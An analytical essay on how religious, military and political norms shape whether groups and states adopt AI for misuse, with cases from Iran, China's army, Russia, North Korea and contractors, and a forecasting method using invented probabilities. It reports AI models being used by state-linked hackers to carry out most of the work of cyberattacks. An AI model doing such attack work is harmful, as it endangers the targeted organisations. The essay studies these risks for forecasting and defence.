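The ruling lost much of its standing in the months after Khamenei's death. Iranian state television was still praising it in July 2026, in Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026). By October a lawmaker, Ahmad Naderi, was predicting that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, would rule differently on nuclear weapons, according to International Business Times' *Iranian Lawmaker Calls For Obtaining a Nuclear Weapon* (2026). On 30 October one of Tehran's Friday prayer leaders said revising nuclear doctrine was a national demand. Two weeks later, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from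 NPT* (2026) reported that parliament was discussing leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

In early November, President Masoud Pezeshkian still supported a peaceful nuclear doctrine, and the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council said the leadership had made no new decision. Goldberg (2026), in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*, reports that a senior general, Mohammad Jafar Asadi, said on 22 November that rulings such as the fatwa against nuclear weapons could change with circumstances, but only qualified jurists could change them. Hindustan Times' *‘No fatwa anymore’* (2026) reports that in early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the American interviewer Tucker Carlson that there was no such fatwa any more. Iran's government has therefore stopped presenting the prohibition as binding. However,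 a foreign minister cannot issue or revoke a fatwa, Mojtaba Khamenei is not known to have ruled either way, and no jurist with the authority to permit the weapon is known to have done so.

If Iran now builds a bomb, that will not prove that the ruling had prevented it, because two wars in two years gave Iran's leaders a much stronger reason to want one just as the ruling lost its author. The episode does show how suddenly a prohibition that depends on one man's authority can weaken.

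Iran's leaders have shown no similar scruples about AI. Mojtaba Khamenei's official website used two AI-generated posters to illustrate its 31 October report that he had met his commanders. One showed a missile marked "no geographical limit".

### Service culture and the aircraft carrier

Armed services also have norms about what a proper officer does, and these can delay the adoption of a technology that no law or scripture forbids. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz discussed these norms and first set out adoption capacity theory, which he also applied to suicide bombing. In this theory, the financial demand on a state is lower if the technology also has civilian uses, which spread its cost. The organisational demand is greater for a service that defines its task narrowly, spends little on experiments, or has existed for a long time without having to change. States that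 cannot meet the demands of an innovation can ally with a state that has it or look for a cheaper way to counter it.

A navy that adopts aircraft carriers has to both pay for the ships, aircraft, escorts and years of training, and reorganise itself around pilots. Britain had the first flat-decked carrier in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on British ships, and many naval officers thought of aeroplanes as scouts for the battleships. The United States forced its navy to change with a 1926 law that reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, so ambitious captains learned to fly in middle age. Ernest King, who later ran the wartime navy, qualified at 48 and William Halsey at 52. Japan also learned to use carriers as its main striking force, and sent six to attack Pearl Harbor.

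Horowitz distinguishes owning a carrier from mastering carrier warfare, which far fewer navies did. The Soviet Union is his clearest case of a rich state that fell short. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, explains that the Soviet navy had money and experts who had studied Germany's experience, but could not build a carrier comparable to America's, partly because of the organisational demands of operating a dominant navy.

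Strategic need is another possible explanation besides capacity. The Soviet Union was a land power that mainly needed to keep American ships away from its coasts, and it built submarines and long-range missiles that could sink a carrier and cost much less than one. Gilli and Gilli's criticism of Horowitz's work on suicide bombing therefore applies here too. It is also hard to tell whether an admiral who trusted battleships was following a norm or was just used to them. The norm is easier to see in promotions, since a service that gives its best commands to battleship officers penalises those who choose to fly.

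Armies, like militant groups, should find it easy to use AI for translation and routine reports. Staff officers have reason to resist a model that proposes targets or orders, because their training and promotion depend on doing that work themselves. Quick adoption of AI for paperwork is therefore not a sign that AI for command will follow soon.

### The Party and the army's AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, answers to the Communist Party rather than the state. Political commissars serve beside commanders with equal authority and are responsible for loyalty. This gives China's leaders reasons both to want AI in the army and to fear it.

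A leader who distrusts his officers may hope that AI will let him depend on them less. A mid-2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers and the PLA's growing enthusiasm for AI both respond to the problem of controlling an army whose competence Xi does not fully trust. The analysis draws on more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, of which about 57,000 deal with AI, command or Party control. AI could in principle give the centre an independent check on commanders' reports, and offer inexperienced replacements some of the advice that the purged generals would have given.

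But a system of this kind learns from what officers report. If they fear a purge, they will report what their superiors want to read, and the system will give confident advice based on bad information. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of the analysis emphasises that political pressure is distorting the data. A leader may trust the system because it seems free of the officers' bias, even though it has learned that bias from their reports.

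The Party would also find it hard to supervise an officer who follows an AI model's advice. A commissar can question a commander about his reasons but cannot usefully question a model, and he may not know enough to judge its advice. According to the summary, Chinese military publications consistently insist that human commanders keep responsibility and make the final decisions. Western armies have similar rules, mainly for legal and ethical reasons, but in China the rule also ensures that the Party has someone to punish if an attack goes wrong.

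The *PLA Daily* is a better guide to what leaders want soldiers to believe than to what units do. Other Chinese writing suggests that the caution also reflects doubts about the technology. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of Chinese-language sources by a research centre at Georgetown University, found many Chinese defence experts worried that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, hit friendly forces, escalate a war or fight badly. Engineers with those doubts and commissars anxious about control would both recommend keeping a person in charge.

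Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that the army's use of AI was "spotty" and that the dual command could hinder rapid decisions. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may limit what the PLA gains from systems that advise commanders, but also mentions a possible shortage of skilled staff and dependence on foreign chips. Nobody has separated the effect of political control from the effects of these other problems. The argument that political control limits the benefits of AI is more convincing for battlefield command, where speed matters, than for analysis or planning, where a commissar has time to read the result.

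The Party has less reason to hesitate over surveillance, because AI used for that purpose serves the supervisors. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, describes the Party as treating China's advanced AI systems partly as instruments of political control. The report was written to warn Washington, but in October 2025 OpenAI also reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help draft proposals for monitoring social media. These people were using a tool that their own state blocks for ordinary citizens.

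### Russia's looser control

Russia's rulers also worry about loyalty, but they rely more on the security services than on commissars with a veto. The war in Ukraine has repeatedly made them give way to soldiers' needs. In July 2024, for example, parliament took up a bill that would let commanders detain soldiers for carrying internet-connected phones in the war zone, where the devices could reveal positions. Military bloggers objected that troops used phones and tablets to fly drones and direct artillery, and legislators then exempted devices needed for combat tasks.

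Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that Western AI models were biased and in effect cancelled Russian culture, and he wanted Russian models instead. But in July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software, which it linked to Russian military intelligence, that sent requests to a Chinese open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face. The hackers seem to have chosen a model that worked without caring whether it was Russian. They were not disobeying Putin, since his remarks were not an order to them, but their choice suggests that distrust of foreign models at the top of the state did not reach the people running its operations.

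### Contractors, patriots and workers abroad

People who are not formally state employees do much of states' online work. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon, alleging that it hacked for China's security and police ministries, sometimes on request and sometimes on its own initiative, and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A contractor paid by result has a strong reason to use any tool that gets him into more inboxes, and a client who wants the contents has little reason to ask how he got them. In the inequality that describes when affiliates defy a ban, such a contractor's gain is large and his likely punishment small.

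Russia's patriotic hackers depend on the state's tolerance and sometimes its money. In December 2025 the US Justice Department alleged that Russian military intelligence had funded one group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, and that employees of a state-backed organisation had taken part in another, NoName057(16). NoName057(16) recruited volunteers to flood websites with traffic and paid the most active in cryptocurrency. There is little public evidence on how much such volunteers use AI.

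North Korea controls its periphery much more tightly. It bars almost all its citizens from the global internet, but places thousands of technology workers in foreign companies under false identities and takes most of their pay. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers were using Claude to write code, pass interviews and communicate with colleagues, and seemed unable to do the work without it. The regime had previously needed years to train such people, so AI removed a limit on how many it could send. Pyongyang decides who may go online, much as Boko Haram's commanders reserve chatbots for themselves, but it lets the people it selects use American software.

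In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it judged with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each attack. It also reported finding passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not establish whether the operators were soldiers, intelligence officers or contractors. The FBI attributed the Artex attacks of autumn 2026 to criminals and "state-sponsored" groups, which leaves the same question open.

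### Whether restraint at the centre moves AI use outwards

A government that restricts AI in its own forces might leave the work to contractors. Contractors can buy foreign AI subscriptions more easily than an officer on a closed network can, they work without a political commissar, and the state can deny responsibility if they are caught. This is plausible, particularly for hacking and propaganda, where the client cares more about results than methods.

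The public record does not show that restraint inside state forces pushes AI work out to contractors and volunteers. States used both long before chatbots existed, because they were cheap, skilled and deniable. State leaderships have not consistently avoided AI either, since the PLA's newspaper promotes it and Iran's supreme leader publishes AI-generated posters. China's restraint is mostly about who makes the final decision in war. Hacking companies such as i-Soon do not make that decision, so a rule against letting a model choose targets would hardly push more phishing towards them.

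Threat reports also inevitably overstate activity at the periphery relative to the centre, because a company can see only the accounts on its own service. An officer who uses a Chinese model on a military network will never appear in OpenAI's figures, but a contractor who prefers ChatGPT might. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian state-backed groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the hackers it tracked, and that Russian ones used it very little. It suggested that the Russians might be avoiding Western platforms for security, using Russian products or running models themselves. Low use of Gemini could therefore reflect a rule against foreign AI, or heavy use of AI that Google cannot see.

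In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a covert campaign against the government's critics. The reports described hundreds of operators, as well as AI models that the campaign ran on its own machines. OpenAI learned of those models only because a participant in the campaign had edited the reports with an American chatbot.

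Better evidence would be a dated ban on AI tools inside a particular agency, followed by a rise in the agency's contracts for the same work and records showing its contractors using the banned tools. The ban would then be the likely cause of the outsourcing. Leaked files from a company like i-Soon could contain such records. Without such a case, state-linked contractors' use of AI is good evidence that they find it useful, but very weak evidence of what their governments forbid.

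## How to put group norms into a misuse forecast

A forecaster who learns that a group's leaders disapprove of AI has to decide how much to change an estimate. The case for changing it at all rests on four claims:

1. Nobody can misuse AI without first adopting it.
2. A group's norms change when its members adopt a tool, and sometimes whether they do.
3. Outsiders can find out what those norms are in time to use them.
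4. Past technologies resemble AI closely enough to show how large the effect is.

If all four claims are true, forecasters should do better when they know a group's norms as well as its means. But each claim faces a serious objection.

### Objections to the four claims

A forecaster should estimate lone attackers separately, with no reduction for norms, because they may answer to no group. In April 2025, Vienna authorities arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser for planning attacks on the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. No commander could have forbidden him to use ChatGPT. CSIS considers radicalised individuals and small cells the most persistent terrorist threat in the United States, and expects AI to make them modestly more competent.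 Many of them want the approval of online circles, so norms may still influence them, but there is no good evidence that such a circle has stopped anyone from questioning a chatbot in private.

Norms may also follow usefulness and have little effect on when groups adopt a tool. Jihadist leaders have tended to approve a tool after supporters showed that it worked, and Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca argued that groups find excuses to drop a rule that gets in their way. ETA's refusal of a volunteer for a suicide attack suggests that groups don't always do so. But the case that norms have little effect on timing is strong for private use of AI, since the two Boko Haram factions were training commanders to use it within a year or two of ChatGPT's release.

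One objection is that the most dangerous uses leave no public trace. Juelich's findings on Boko Haram appeared about two years after most of the use they described. Broekaert and Clarke add that the authorities never publicly discuss many foiled plots, so the small number of known AI-assisted plots is a poor guide to the true number. Outsiders can learn about norms from supporters' arguments and official rulings, but supporters don't plan most attacks, and rulings often come late.

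Finally, most of the evidence comes from technologies and tactics unlike AI, such as suicide attacks, which kill the user, and beheading videos, which are made to be seen. A chatbot is cheap, private and easy to give up, and it improves while people are still arguing about it. A norm that kept a group from using a tool that barely changed might not hold for one that becomes much more useful every year. Past cases are therefore a better guide to which uses of AI will meet resistance than to how long the resistance will last.

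Norms should change forecasts about organised groups, mainly for uses of AI that other people can see. The size of the change will be a judgement, and the forecaster should state it openly.

### Building the estimate

The forecaster first needs an event that can be checked later. "Al-Shabaab adopts AI" is too vague, because it could mean anything from one fighter asking a chatbot a question to a staffed AI unit. "Al-Shabaab's official outlet publishes a video with an AI-generated presenter before 2028" is much better because it is specific enough to check.

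The wording of a forecast question also determines whether hidden use of AI counts. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. A state could have used AI in such an attack without the answer becoming yes, if investigators never established that AI was involved or which state was responsible. A yes is therefore less likely than a state using AI to disrupt infrastructure, and a forecaster who confuses the two probabilities will underestimate the danger.

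The next step is to estimate a base rate, which is how often similar groups adopted similar tools in the past. If half of comparable groups adopted a comparable tool within two years, and the chance was the same each year, the annual chance was about 29 percent, since a 71 percent chance of not adopting each year leaves about 50 percent without the tool after two years (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). Base rates for software should come from other software where possible, such as encrypted messaging or social media, rather than from weapons, which require parts and workshops. Published cases overrepresent adopters because few people write about groups that ignored a tool.

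A forecast should not count a group's failed attempts to use AI as rejection of it. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption in four phases: flawed experiments, improvement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and then competition with the authorities trying to stop it. A group whose first AI videos are clumsy may be in the first phase. But some technologies never reach the later phases, and Broekaert and Clarke note that earlier warnings about virtual and augmented reality did not consider how the Islamic State adopts technology.

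The forecaster then asks whether the use is visible or private. The base rate for private uses such as planning, coding or research can stay almost unchanged unless there is evidence that leaders monitor members closely. For visible uses, an active norm justifies a reduction, which should be larger for official outlets that depend on the people who object and close to zero for anonymous supporters.

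The next inputs are the central leadership's stance, which may be a ban, silence or approval, and the number of affiliates that could adopt the tool without asking. Silence should not count as a ban, because jihadist leaders have often let supporters experiment first. Each affiliate needs its own estimate, which should be higher if the affiliate has its own money, is hard to replace or could easily join a rival.

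### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A movement's centre has banned some use of AI, and the movement has ten affiliates, each with a 10 percent chance of defying the ban in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one defies the ban is therefore 65 percent. In general, for *n* affiliates that each defy with probability *p*, it is

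1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the centre is stricter and each affiliate has only a 2 percent chance of defying it, the chance that at least one does falls to 18 percent. Getting that down to 10 percent would require a chance of about 1 percent per affiliate. A ban that nearly every affiliate respects can still fail somewhere in a large movement. Over a three-year forecast, the 65 percent becomes 96 percent and the 18 percent becomes 45 percent.

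But affiliates do not decide independently, because they read the same rulings and may all be tempted by the same new product or notice at the same time that the central leadership has lost control. Suppose that such conditions raise each affiliate's chance of defiance to 42 percent in one year out of five, and that it is 2 percent in the other four. The average is still 10 percent. But the chance that at least one affiliate defies the ban in a given year is about 35 percent, down from 65 percent if they decided independently, because the defiance is concentrated in the bad years. The chance that three or more defy it in the same year rises from 7 to 17 percent.

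If affiliates defy the ban only because another has already done so, this copying does not change the chance of a first breach, but it increases the number of breaches that follow.

An affiliate that defies a ban also has to use the tool well enough to do harm. Suppose two of the ten are skilled and have a 50 percent chance of using it effectively, three have a 10 percent chance, and five have a 1 percent chance. The table shows three ways defiance might be spread among them, each averaging 10 percent.

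| Affiliates | Chance of using the tool well | Defiance if all are alike | Defiance if the skilled are bolder | Defiance if the skilled are more loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two skilled | 50% | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Three middling | 10% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| Five unskilled | 1% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| **Chance that at least one defies the ban and uses the tool well** | | **13%** | **29%** | **6%** |

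The average level of defiance is the same in every column, but the answer varies almost fivefold. Learning about the two skilled affiliates is therefore much more useful than refining the average for all ten. The middle case is quite realistic, because LockBit kept an affiliate who was earning it money after he attacked a children's hospital.

The last step is to add lone supporters. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that one of them uses the tool effectively. If all the affiliates are alike, the total rises from 13 to 17 percent. If a stricter centre cut each affiliate's chance of defying it from 10 to 2 percent, the total would fall to about 8 percent. This fivefold drop in defiance cuts the total by only a little over half, and no ban could bring it below 5 percent.

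### Signs that should change the estimate

A forecaster can revise these numbers as evidence arrives by estimating how much more often a sign would appear if the group had adopted the tool than if it had not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four, that a movement has begun institutional use of AI. An unofficial outlet then publishes a guide to using chatbots safely. If such guides appear three times as often in movements that have begun, the odds become three to four, or 43 percent. If a favourable official ruling follows, and such rulings are twice as common in movements that have begun, the figure rises to 60 percent. This second update is right only if the ruling is independent of the guide. If the same few enthusiasts wrote both, the ruling adds very little.

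The Islamic State's record gives some idea of which signs come early. Qimam's unofficial guide to ChatGPT appeared at about the time Islamic State operatives began training commanders in Nigeria. A forecaster who waited for the Afghan branch's ruling would have been nearly two years behind one who took the guide seriously. This is only one movement, though, and guides may not always come first. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that supporters' conversations about how they actually use AI may be some of the most valuable intelligence on coming attacks.

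The weights in the next table are judgements from a handful of cases.

| Sign | What it suggests | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers, equipment or paid accounts reach an affiliate | Institutional use is starting, whatever the doctrine | Large increase, including for private use |
| An unofficial guide to safe use appears | Supporters already use the tool and fear detection | Moderate increase |
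| Supporters argue over whether a use is permitted | Some have begun and others object | Increase for anonymous supporters, decrease for official outlets |
| The centre or a branch rules in favour | Leaders are approving an existing practice | Small increase, mostly for open use |
| The group retracts the ruling | The wording embarrassed it, or rivals mocked it | Almost none if the practical advice stays up |
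| Leaders announce the same ban again | Members are ignoring it | Increase in estimated current use |
| Leaders punish users repeatedly | The centre can detect use and cares about it | Decrease, if the punishments are real |
| No public sign appears | Very little about private use | Slight decrease, larger for propaganda |

A repeated ban, such as Akhundzada's on smartphones, is easy to misread as a rule that is becoming stricter.

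### How earlier forecasts did

Afghan Witness relied partly on a norm in a forecast it made on 19 June 2024. It assessed that the use of AI newsreaders was "likely to be a transitory trend" among younger supporters and that established media groups might not take it up, citing content moderation and moral objections. It also noted that online video generators were expensive and often blocked illegal material.

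Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Afghan Witness gave no percentage, so any score requires an assumption about what "likely" meant. Even if it meant 65 percent, the score depends on whether the forecast was about newsreaders or about AI-made propaganda in general, and the text can be read either way.

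The forecast would get a good score, 0.12, if it were judged only on newsreaders, because the format faded within weeks and no established outlet is known to have made it a regular feature. It would score 0.42 if it were judged on AI-made propaganda, which is worse than a 50% forecast would have done. By 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue was counting millions of views for AI-made jihadist fan videos, though trolls and other hangers-on made some of them.

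The half of Afghan Witness's forecast about established outlets has held up better for AI presenters than for less visible uses, since official Islamic State outlets appear to have used AI for images and translation. A forecaster who separated visible from less visible uses would expect this, but that distinction is easier to make with hindsight. Afghan Witness also assumed that the obstacles of June 2024 would last, but video tools have since become cheaper and easier to use.

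Britain's NCSC published no allowance for hackers' norms in its cyber forecasts. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, which means a probability of at least 95 percent on the scale British intelligence analysts use. The judgement was probably correct in the weak sense that AI-written phishing added something to the total. But nobody counts how many attacks AI caused, and the marked rise that the NCSC later reported began in September 2026, about eight months after the two years ended.

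In its next forecast, in May 2025, the NCSC expected more frequent and intense intrusions by 2027, and the rise in intrusions in autumn 2026 fits this well. In June 2026 the agency was apparently more cautious about a related danger. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale. Three months later attackers were already doing something close to this, so the date looks too late, although it is debatable whether they were doing it "at scale".

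On this short record, forecasts that left norms out did at least as well as the one that used them. The comparison is not quite fair, because criminals and state hackers have fewer scruples about AI than religious militants. Still, it suggests that forecasters of cyberattacks should give more weight to the price and quality of tools than to hackers' opinions of them.

### Two current forecasts

Broekaert and Clarke's 2026 forecast covers how the Islamic State, and possibly other jihadists, may use AI over the next 12 months and beyond. They think it almost certain that more attackers inspired by the group will ask ordinary chatbots for personalised advice. They think it highly likely that the group or its supporters will spread AI-made propaganda through large bot networks, and that the Afghan branch's classes for propagandists will cover AI. They expect at least some of the drone techniques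 developed in Ukraine to reach Islamic State branches in places such as Somalia and the Sahel, but doubt that cells there could match Ukraine's costly systems. They consider AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks and large drone swarms unlikely but foreseeable.

Norms enter this forecast mostly as encouragement to use AI. Broekaert and Clarke base it on the Afghan branch's endorsement of AI for certain purposes, supporters' wish to keep experimenting, and the movement's use of AI mainly to save effort. Elsewhere they describe the newsreader dispute and acknowledge that ideology can constrain innovation, but they don't make any of their forecasts less likely, or later, because of a religious objection. That is reasonable for private advice from chatbots, but less so for official propaganda, where the image rule has probably had some effect.

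Several of the predictions are also hard to score. A prediction that "more" attackers will use chatbots comes true if the number rises by one. Broekaert and Clarke say in one place that the Islamic State will likely experiment in the longer term with microtargeting, the use of personal data to aim messages at very small audiences, and in another that the group and its supporters are highly likely to do this. A number and a date would have removed the ambiguity.

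In its latest assessment, published in November 2026, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and enlarge existing techniques, not to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). That expectation already looks a little cautious, since attackers were handing whole attacks to agents such as Artex by the autumn.

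The assessment does estimate intent for at least one state. Constantin reports that the NCSC called China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judged it highly likely that China intends to do so. But wanting to attack infrastructure is different from having rules about who may use AI and for what, and none of the judgements that Constantin and O'Sullivan report depends on such rules. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) treats hostile actors' goals as largely fixed and predicts that AI will change their speed, scale and efficiency.

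NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so its analysts may know more than they publish. A norm could affect their forecast in one way. If China's army insists that commanders approve each important decision, its own units may adopt autonomous agents more slowly than its contractors do.

### Published risk models and intent

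AI companies' published frameworks mostly do not estimate intent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies usually test capability and then add safeguards without measuring risk, so they cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Leaving intent out has an advantage in release decisions, because a product sold worldwide will reach people whose norms nobody has studied. But it gives little help in predicting which groups will misuse the product first, or how.

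Murray and colleagues apply their method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much difference AI would make. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Knowledge of group norms could help reduce the large uncertainty about attackers and attempts.

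However, the method assumes that adoption has already happened. Murray and colleagues calculate the extra risk when AI is "fully used by all threat actors", and they assume that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities. This gives a sensible upper estimate for a given level of capability. A forecaster who wanted an estimate for a particular year could scale it down by the share of attackers who have adopted AI:

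Expected harm = *B* + *s* × (*U* − *B*)

Here *B* is the expected harm without AI, *U* is the expected harm if every attacker uses it, and *s* is the share of attackers who use it. With invented figures of $100 million for *B*, $160 million for *U* and one half for *s*, the formula gives an expected harm of $130 million. It assumes that adopters are typical attackers. If the most skilled adopt first, as the study of hacker forums suggests, this estimate would be too low.

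Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk that individuals or very small groups cause an epidemic, and explicitly estimates how many people would try. The model multiplies the number of people of each type, the share able to make a virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. It then multiplies the result by the likely deaths to get the expected harm.

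Righetti estimates that, among people with the means, about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try each year, compared with 0.03 per million people with science degrees and 0.01 per million of everyone else. He assumes the last two rates would double if AI became good enough at coaching people through the laboratory work and the planning. That would double those groups' contribution to the risk, on top of any increase in the number of people who are able, so AI affects willingness as well as ability in his model. With all the changes combined, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent if nobody adds further safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

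The rate of trying presumably reflects moral revulsion, lack of interest and a preference for easier weapons, and Righetti's figures do not separate them. The attackers he considers have no leaders, so a group's ruling would matter only if it influenced people who act alone. The 90 percent range for his higher estimate runs from 0.15 to about 13 percent a year, so a norm that halved the rate of trying would be hard to notice.

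Expert surveys usually combine intent with other factors in a single number. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study that asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports one expert estimate of 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also strengthened their safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

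*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about a much broader event. It gives median probabilities of 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Neither survey's headline figures show how much the forecasters relied on assumptions about who would want to cause harm. Asking the same people how many groups would try to cause harm, and how their answer would change if a group's leaders banned the tool, would show whether they think norms matter at all.
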